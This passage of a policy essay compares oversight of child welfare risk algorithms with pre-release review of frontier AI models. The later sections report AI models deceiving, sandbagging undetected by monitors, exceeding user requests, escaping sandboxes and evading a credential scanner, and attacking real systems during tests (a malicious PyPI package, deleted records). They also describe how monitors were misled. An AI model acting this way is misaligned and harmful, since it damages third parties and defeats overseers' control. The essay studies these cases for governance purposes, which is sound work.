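The top of the fraction is how common that combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has records of 1,000 investigations, 400 of them of migrants. Investigators found a problem in 240 of those 400 cases and in 260 of the other 600. A migrant's record with a problem then gets a weight of (0.4 × 0.5) / 0.24, or 0.83, and one without a problem gets 1.25. After weighting, half the cases in each group have a problem, so the model no longer learns that migrants are more suspect.

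The correction is reasonable if investigators scrutinized migrants more closely in the past, but it hides a real difference if they did not, and nobody can tell which is true from the records alone. The correction is also fitted to one set of past cases, so it can overcorrect when the applicants change.

In Amsterdam, the reweighted model performed much more evenly on the old data. This is a clear case of a test before deployment leading to changes in the tool itself, rather than only to training or leaflets.

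#### The objection and the pilot

The city also presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. Members feared that the model would treat applicants as suspects and repeat past discrimination. The council wanted the project stopped but had no veto, and the city went on to pilot the model on real applications in 2023.

The pilot lasted about three months. Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at picking out the applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also returned in a different form, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for welfare, ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000.

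The failed pilot was the main cause, as failed tests were in England and Japan. The council's objection didn't stop the pilot, though it may have made it politically harder to try the model again. The city's earlier work still mattered, because officials had said in advance that they wanted fewer, better-chosen investigations and less bias, so they could hardly describe the results as a success. They had also limited the harm by running a short trial before deciding whether to adopt the tool permanently.

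Some opponents would say the episode vindicates the council, since the city spent the money and exposed real applicants to an unfair model before reaching the conclusion the recipients had reached at the start. But the council objected on principle, so its objection would have applied equally to a model that worked. A supporter could also point out that caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, and their choices can be biased too. The city could continue to apply the same bias tests to those choices.

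A child protection agency would find it harder to learn as much in three months. Investigators can soon tell whether a welfare applicant made an error, but harm to a child may not come to light for years, if ever. The agency could still count the flags at its hotline and compare them across groups as quickly as Amsterdam did.

### The federal campaign for predictive tools

The United States government is now encouraging many more child welfare agencies to adopt predictive risk models. In its March 2026 brief, the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) argues that the manual tools most agencies use are slow, prone to human error and poor at prediction. It describes automated models as more accurate and consistent, and cites trials and other studies as evidence that they make children safer and reduce disparities. Besides hotline screening, ACF suggests using the models to oversee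 investigations, assign staff and match children with foster carers.

The evidence from Colorado and Pittsburgh gives that case some support, though the effects were modest or uncertain. The brief's key points do not mention an ethics review or an impact assessment. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) does not quote a demand for either one, but it says an internal agency report called for transparency and for feedback loops to check that the tools work. The internal report also cautioned that the tools cannot replace a strong workforce.

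In May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) offered states $6 million for pilot projects in predictive analytics. *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026) says the money will help agencies set up governance, train staff, engage communities and evaluate the results. ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) gives the detailed conditions.

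| Safeguard | What the grant notice requires |
|---|---|
| Consultation | Agencies should engage families and communities in design and oversight |
| Human judgement | Staff should use the model alongside professional judgement, with opportunities to override it |
| Monitoring | Agencies must explain how they will recalibrate the model and check its risk thresholds |
| Research ethics | Applicants must submit a form showing approval for research on people, or an exemption |
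| Ethical experience | Reviewers consider it as one of nine items under organisational capacity |
| Approval before use | The federal Children's Bureau reviews and approves the planning stages |

The last of these lets somebody outside the state agency hold up a project. But the Children's Bureau belongs to the organisation that is promoting the tools, and the notice does not tie the Bureau's approval to any ethical standard. The research form does not substitute for an ethics review, just as research approval did not in Colorado, and many agencies may be able to claim an exemption. The notice's main requirements include neither an independent ethics review nor a published impact assessment.

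The scoring of applications also reflects what the agency values. Organisational capacity is worth 40 of 120 points and evaluation is worth 10. Applicants could earn another 10 for belonging to A Home for Every Child, the administration's campaign to have at least one foster home for every child who needs one. The evaluation criteria cover goals, data and progress but do not include a comparison group, so an applicant could meet them in full and still not know whether its tool had made children safer.

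Money is also a constraint, since each grant is worth at most $600,000 over three years. Allegheny County spent about $405,000 on its two outside evaluations alone, or two-thirds of the largest grant. The federal agency asks applicants to state what share they will spend on evaluation, so it could have set a minimum for that share.

Another condition may discourage agencies from looking for racial bias. It bars them from spending the grant on "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" activities, including related research, to the extent the law permits such a ban. Yet the same notice calls for experience with equity and "bias mitigation", so agencies could reasonably treat checking error rates by race as ordinary quality control. A cautious state lawyer might still advise against it, even though the studies that revealed the most about Pittsburgh's tool all compared racial groups.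 The agency offering the grant could remove the doubt with one sentence of guidance.

#### Who received the money

StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* lists the winners, chosen from 21 applications: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Some plan to sort hotline calls, while others will work on foster placements or reducing paperwork. These uses carry very different risks. A tool that fills in forms may need only a light check, but one that helps decide which families to investigate needs at least as much scrutiny as Pittsburgh's tool received.

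Alex Adams, who heads the agency, told StateScoop that all the projects "focus on decision support, not decision making". Supporters outside government make the same point. The think tank FREOPP says the core question is whether staff should keep making life-and-death decisions without all the available information and modern tools. That is a fair challenge to anyone who would keep the old system, but a weaker argument against a review, which can approve a tool and still improve it. A tool described as decision support can also come with a strong default, as in Allegheny's high-risk protocol.

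Adams said the agency would track the pilots alongside data from A Home for Every Child. That initiative's ratio of foster homes to children is a poor measure of whether a hotline tool works, because it improves when agencies recruit more foster parents or remove fewer children, even if the children left at home are unsafe. Hospital records, which the Colorado researchers used, would be far more informative.

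The grants may not be the main way these tools spread. Adams pointed out that any state can claim federal money for half of certain costs of a predictive model without waiting for another round of grants. States that do so would not automatically take on the grant programme's duties to engage families and evaluate results. The ten pilots were due to start on 30 September 2026, so most of the grant winners probably still have time to commission a review before staff see any scores.

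### New York City: disclosure without approval

New York City's Administration for Children's Services has used a score since 2018, with little outside review, to identify children at high risk of severe harm. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), a highly critical article, reports that the agency now has six algorithms. The original uses 279 variables and was trained on cases in 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. Severe harm is closer to what an agency wants to prevent than removal, the proxy outcome used in Pittsburgh.

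The variables are more contentious. They include the mother's age, the family's neighbourhood, whether a parent was abused as a child, and earlier contact with the agency, even when investigators found nothing. Others cover how the family manages its money and whether it can provide food and clothing. Defector treats these as measures of poverty. Some could also indicate danger, since a child who goes without food is at risk whatever the cause, but a family that lacks money may need financial help more than an investigation.

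City law requires a yearly public list of the algorithms that agencies use. According to Defector, the entries do not explain in detail what data the models were trained on or how caseworkers use them. The public learned about the 279 variables from an investigation by the news site The Markup only in 2025, seven years after the model went into use.

The agency also did its own technical audit. The auditors found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", which the agency attributes partly to real differences between groups and partly to bias. Many agencies have been less candid. But the agency had built its work around the model, and it also decided whether the variation was acceptable. No outsider had to agree.

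The agency says public oversight is unnecessary because the algorithms only pick out cases for staff to review and do not make final decisions. A second look by experienced staff may indeed protect a child or correct a colleague's mistake. But the extra attention also has consequences for families, as the Black parents Washington interviewed in the city described. Canada's definition covers systems that help staff assess people, even if staff make every decision, so a federal department there would have had to complete the questionnaire and publish the result before using such a model. In New York, the agency could start by publishing its audit every year, with error rates for each racial group and the number of flagged families whose cases changed after the extra review.

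## Review of frontier AI models before release

New York's child protection agency audited its own model and decided for itself whether the results were acceptable. The companies that build frontier models do much the same, although they run far more tests and publish more of the results.

### What a review consists of

Before releasing a model, a company measures what the model can do and how it behaves, and compares the results with thresholds in its own safety policy. If the model crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards. It then publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests and their results.

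OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) deals with severe harms, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in property damage. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. A model reaches the second of three tiers for weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for models that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress.

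Nobody can directly measure whether a model will contribute to a catastrophe, so companies measure proxies, such as its success at breaking into test computers. Developers of child welfare tools also relied on a proxy, but they had tens of thousands of past cases and could check the proxy against real injuries. AI companies have no comparable record of past catastrophes, so they know less about how well a test result predicts one.

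Capability tests can also become less informative over time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the material might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra also did well on that test, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

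Alignment tests examine what a model does when it has a chance to misbehave. In one, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the exercises. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never tried.

Even a perfect result has limits. If a model misbehaves with probability p, the chance that it behaves well in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that n clean tests leave plausible at the usual 95 percent level:

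p ≈ 3/n

A run of 300 tests without a failure rules out failure rates above about 1 percent. But at a 1 percent failure rate, a model that carries out millions of tasks would still fail tens of thousands of times. The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble real use.

Outside organisations, including government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and non-profits such as METR, also test some models by agreement with the developer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports strengthening public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment. OpenAI's own governance framework says only that the company "may" seek input from outside experts.

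### Who can delay or block a release?

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The company says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. OpenAI's leaders can therefore stop a release, but their company also earns money from releasing models.

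The law adds duties to this arrangement, without making developers wait for a licence.

| | What the developer must do | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Test the model and add safeguards above set thresholds | The company's leadership |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the most capable models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | No approval needed, but the European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
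| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model | Nobody, though the state can seek fines |
| Draft bill circulated by Anthropic | Submit to outside evaluation | The government, if it shows a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent |

The EU's powers are the strongest of these, but they are easiest to use after a model is on the market. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to send regulators a safety report and, with some exceptions, to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models. OpenAI presents its framework as a public summary of how it follows the Code, so it has agreed to more than "may" suggests.

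California's law allows fines for large developers that break their published frameworks, which makes some company promises enforceable. No one could enforce Allegheny County's promises to its reviewers in this way. But OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet the legal baseline and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. Anthropic also addresses state requirements in separate documents. The state can most easily enforce the documents written for it, which leaves the more ambitious policies largely under the companies' control.

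Voluntary policies can still matter because legislators borrow from them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes such policies as a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

Congress has not settled the question. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence and would override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording. The court test is demanding because developers hold most of the evidence about their models' dangers. The test also fits poorly with Anthropic's own policy, which recommends that third parties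 decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would ban superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If that is correct, the bill would leave reviewers little to decide.

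### Releases that tests delayed, limited or stopped

In a well-documented case, a risk threshold affected the release of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. It delayed parts of the model's development, strengthened its safeguards and confirmed the rating on 1 September. It released the model on 3 September.

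Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model to reach the threshold, so OpenAI changed its release plan and initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more attempts to get round its restrictions. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of such requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring were meant to catch some of the rest.

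But OpenAI both set the conditions and judged that it had met them. Outsiders had two days to respond to its reasons for going ahead, and the full system card came out with the model. That was still better than in Pittsburgh, where the ethics review came out only after launch.

OpenAI was firmer about its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 but cancelled in late September. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception. The model also went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help, where such behaviour would do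 the most damage.

In this case an internal review stopped a release, which no commissioned ethics review clearly did in child welfare. The decision fits the pattern in England, Japan and Amsterdam, where agencies gave up their tools after the tools failed tests. OpenAI also had less to lose than a company with nothing else to sell, because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. By November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

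The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation before OpenAI confirmed it. A model that is never released usually has no system card, so companies may have dropped other models without the public knowing, as agencies may have done with child welfare tools.

In April 2026 Anthropic cited a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The restriction gave defenders only about two months before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

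### A pledge to pause, and its withdrawal

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, included a stronger condition that required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason is that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company stops while others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor reported that an executive made a similar point to TIME about competitors "blazing ahead". The company now separates what it will do whatever other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It has also promised to follow the recommendations more closely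 if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

The argument is serious, and no child protection agency could have used it, because families do not come under a less careful county when their own drops a risk score. But Anthropic could have foreseen competition in 2023. It also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before keeping it had put the company at any disadvantage. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive, and outsiders now have less reason to rely on the next such promise.

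In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic was replacing hard barriers to release with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He also thought that breaking the commitment openly was more honest than breaking it silently later or changing the policy just before a release. That is fair, and the new policy requires public Risk Reports that critics can examine. But Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. A legally binding pledge, of the kind Veale wanted for Hello Baby, would be harder to change.

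### When the test does the damage

Testing a frontier model can hurt people directly, a risk that families did not face when the English researchers tested models on old child protection records.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It had found the incidents in a search of 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth incident, from January. An outside partner, Irregular, supplied the tests, in which the model had to find a secret hidden on another machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration let it reach the open internet.

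Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It registered an account on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package that fifteen systems installed. It then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model stopped after identifying its surroundings as real.

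Anthropic at first described these as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that view in a fuller assessment in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. In the reruns, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

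Anthropic partly foresaw these faults in its earlier reviews. It had reported milder versions of both, including an occasion when Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials. But its checks before release did not reveal that the faults could be this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

When Anthropic later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. A reviewer who had run it three times would have had about a 99 percent chance of seeing the problem (1 − 0.2³, assuming independent runs). Repeating the old tests more often would have helped much less. As with Allegheny's household rule, the right test is easier to think of afterwards, which is a reason to give several outside groups time to invent their own tests.

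Testing by outside organisations is not necessarily safer than testing by the developer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic now requires partners to meet set conditions before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

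In a comparable failure at OpenAI, models undergoing internal tests with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training as a result. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run.

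### Where the child welfare record carries over

Developers still largely choose who reviews them. Critics of the Pittsburgh review objected that one of its authors had worked with the tool's developers. At AI companies, many reviewers are employees. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whoever is right, a company can reorganise its internal reviewers whenever it likes, and outsiders may learn of it only from the press.

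Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the four incidents improves on the Pittsburgh arrangement. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement lasts eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR the time it needs, but an extension requires both sides to agree. The investigation also began only after the damage had occurred, and the same access would be more useful before release.

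Companies can also change the conditions of approval while a model is under review. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework as Astra approached the framework's top threshold. The announced changes would not simply loosen the rules, since they would add monitoring and extend safeguards to training. Still, a company could get much of the protection of the English researchers' fixed pass mark by judging each model under the rules in force when its training began, or under the new rules if they are stricter.

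Approval for one group of users also tends to lead to wider use. Anthropic expanded access from selected organisations to the public in two months, and OpenAI said from the start that it would expand access to Astra's hacking abilities. Both companies tied wider access to safeguards, but neither has a fresh review before each expansion by someone who can refuse it. Allegheny County also lacked such a review for its hotline scores.

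Much function creep happens outside the developer's control. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical workplace mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. One component adds their recent messages about deadlines, another classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes the reply. A passing complaint becomes a formal report to the employer, although each component may have passed its own test.

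A child protection agency that buys a frontier model to summarise hotline calls would therefore still need its own review. A child could suffer if a summary left out a bruise, but that harm would fall far below a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Dare and Gambrill could ask what happens to a family with a score of 20, but reviewers of a general-purpose model have no equivalent question. People use the same model to write school essays, run software and answer questions about medicines, and an error has different consequences in each case. Reviewers of frontier models have therefore concentrated on a few extreme harms. That focus is sensible for a release decision, but it leaves the companies and agencies that build on the model to deal with ordinary harms.

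It is also harder to compare a new model with what it replaces. In Pittsburgh, the tool and the screeners were doing the same job. OpenAI reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the result). But a more capable model may do more damage each time it misbehaves:

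expected harm = number of incidents × average harm per incident

A model can be better aligned than the last one and still be more dangerous overall. For example, if incidents halve but the average harm per incident triples, total harm rises by 50 percent.

Frontier AI models are also replaced sooner than child welfare tools. Allegheny used the first version of its tool for more than two years before replacing it, long enough for two evaluators to study it. OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 about a month later. An eight-week outside review of Astra would have finished after the model was out of date. Reviewers can partly address this by assessing a company's procedures and a whole family of models, with shorter checks for each release.

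A regression formula also gives the same score whether or not someone is testing it. Frontier models can behave differently if they suspect a test, and Anthropic now warns in its policy that they may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. The company had to instruct the model to do this, so this is evidence that the model is able to evade monitors, not that it is inclined to. The finding still makes a low score on a dangerous skill less reassuring.

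Anthropic's attempts to recreate the Mythos 5 incident illustrate the difficulty. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, always after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The test cannot show whether they would have behaved well in a real setting or were making the same excuse as Mythos 5 and happened to be correct.

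A review scheduled for the release date may come too late, since the intrusions at Hugging Face and elsewhere happened before release. The companies have begun to move their checks earlier. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before employees may use a new model, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides safeguards between research, internal use and public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of the type OpenAI paused. The company hopes these documents will eventually resemble the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which set out evidence that a system is safe enough to operate. Child welfare reviewers never needed such documents, because the only danger in training a regression on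 old files is a breach of privacy.

### Review before release, or monitoring after it?

The best argument for a strong review before release is that some harms cannot be undone. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, an incident report a week later is of little use. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall them. Developers also have the most reason to fix a problem when the release depends on it. After release, customers build products on the model, which makes withdrawing it costly.

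Those who would rely more on monitoring reply that nobody can imagine every failure in advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is good evidence for this. The company gave some employees a model built to work alone for long periods, and it misbehaved in ways that the tests had missed. It was told to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran, and published the results on GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked it from using an access credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task, and then restored limited access.

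Ordinary users find other problems after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and people complained that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. The company reversed the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) use the case in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* to argue for permanent reporting systems like those for vaccine side effects. The public would submit reports, an administrator would look for patterns, and certain patterns would lead to action. Social media can substitute for such a system only when a failure is widespread and entertaining enough for people to share.

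Public reporting depends on people knowing that AI has affected them, so it needs public notice too. ChatGPT users know they are using AI, but many families in Pittsburgh did not know that the hotline scored them, and someone a company rejects on a model's advice may not know either.

Automated monitoring also has weaknesses. OpenAI's system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so such an alert could have prevented much of the harm, and Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch this behaviour. But another of its monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's references to a simulation misled it. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating reasoning. Monitoring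 also requires roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which gives a company under pressure a reason to cut back.

Incident reporting relies on someone finding the incident. Anthropic took seven months to discover the January intrusion. It eventually scanned about 481 million records, far more than a regulator could have demanded without knowing what to look for. Anthropic was unusually candid in its disclosures, but lawmakers cannot assume that every developer will search as thoroughly.

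Opponents of strict review also argue that delay does harm. OpenAI argues that defenders have a short time to repair software with AI before attackers catch up, and restrictions on Astra can interrupt legitimate security work. Limited release answers much of this objection because it gives defenders access first. The argument about competitors is harder for one company or country to answer alone, and it is a better reason for common rules than for having no rules.

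How much to rely on each method depends on the harm. The risk that a model will help someone build weapons calls for a decision before release, because a single success could be catastrophic and testers can at least measure the relevant skills. Misbehaviour during long tasks is easier to discover in limited use, with a monitor that can interrupt the model. User reports may be the best evidence of flattery, manipulation and other harms that build up over many conversations. OpenAI already treats manipulation mainly as a matter for monitoring after release.

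Evidence from limited use can replace part of a review before release only if developers must stop expanding access when the evidence is bad. A developer could state beforehand which incidents would suspend access, such as any unauthorized entry into a real system, and name an outside body that must agree before access resumes. OpenAI decided on its own to pause its long-running model and later to restore it. Both decisions may have been correct, but nobody outside the company had to agree that the model was ready.
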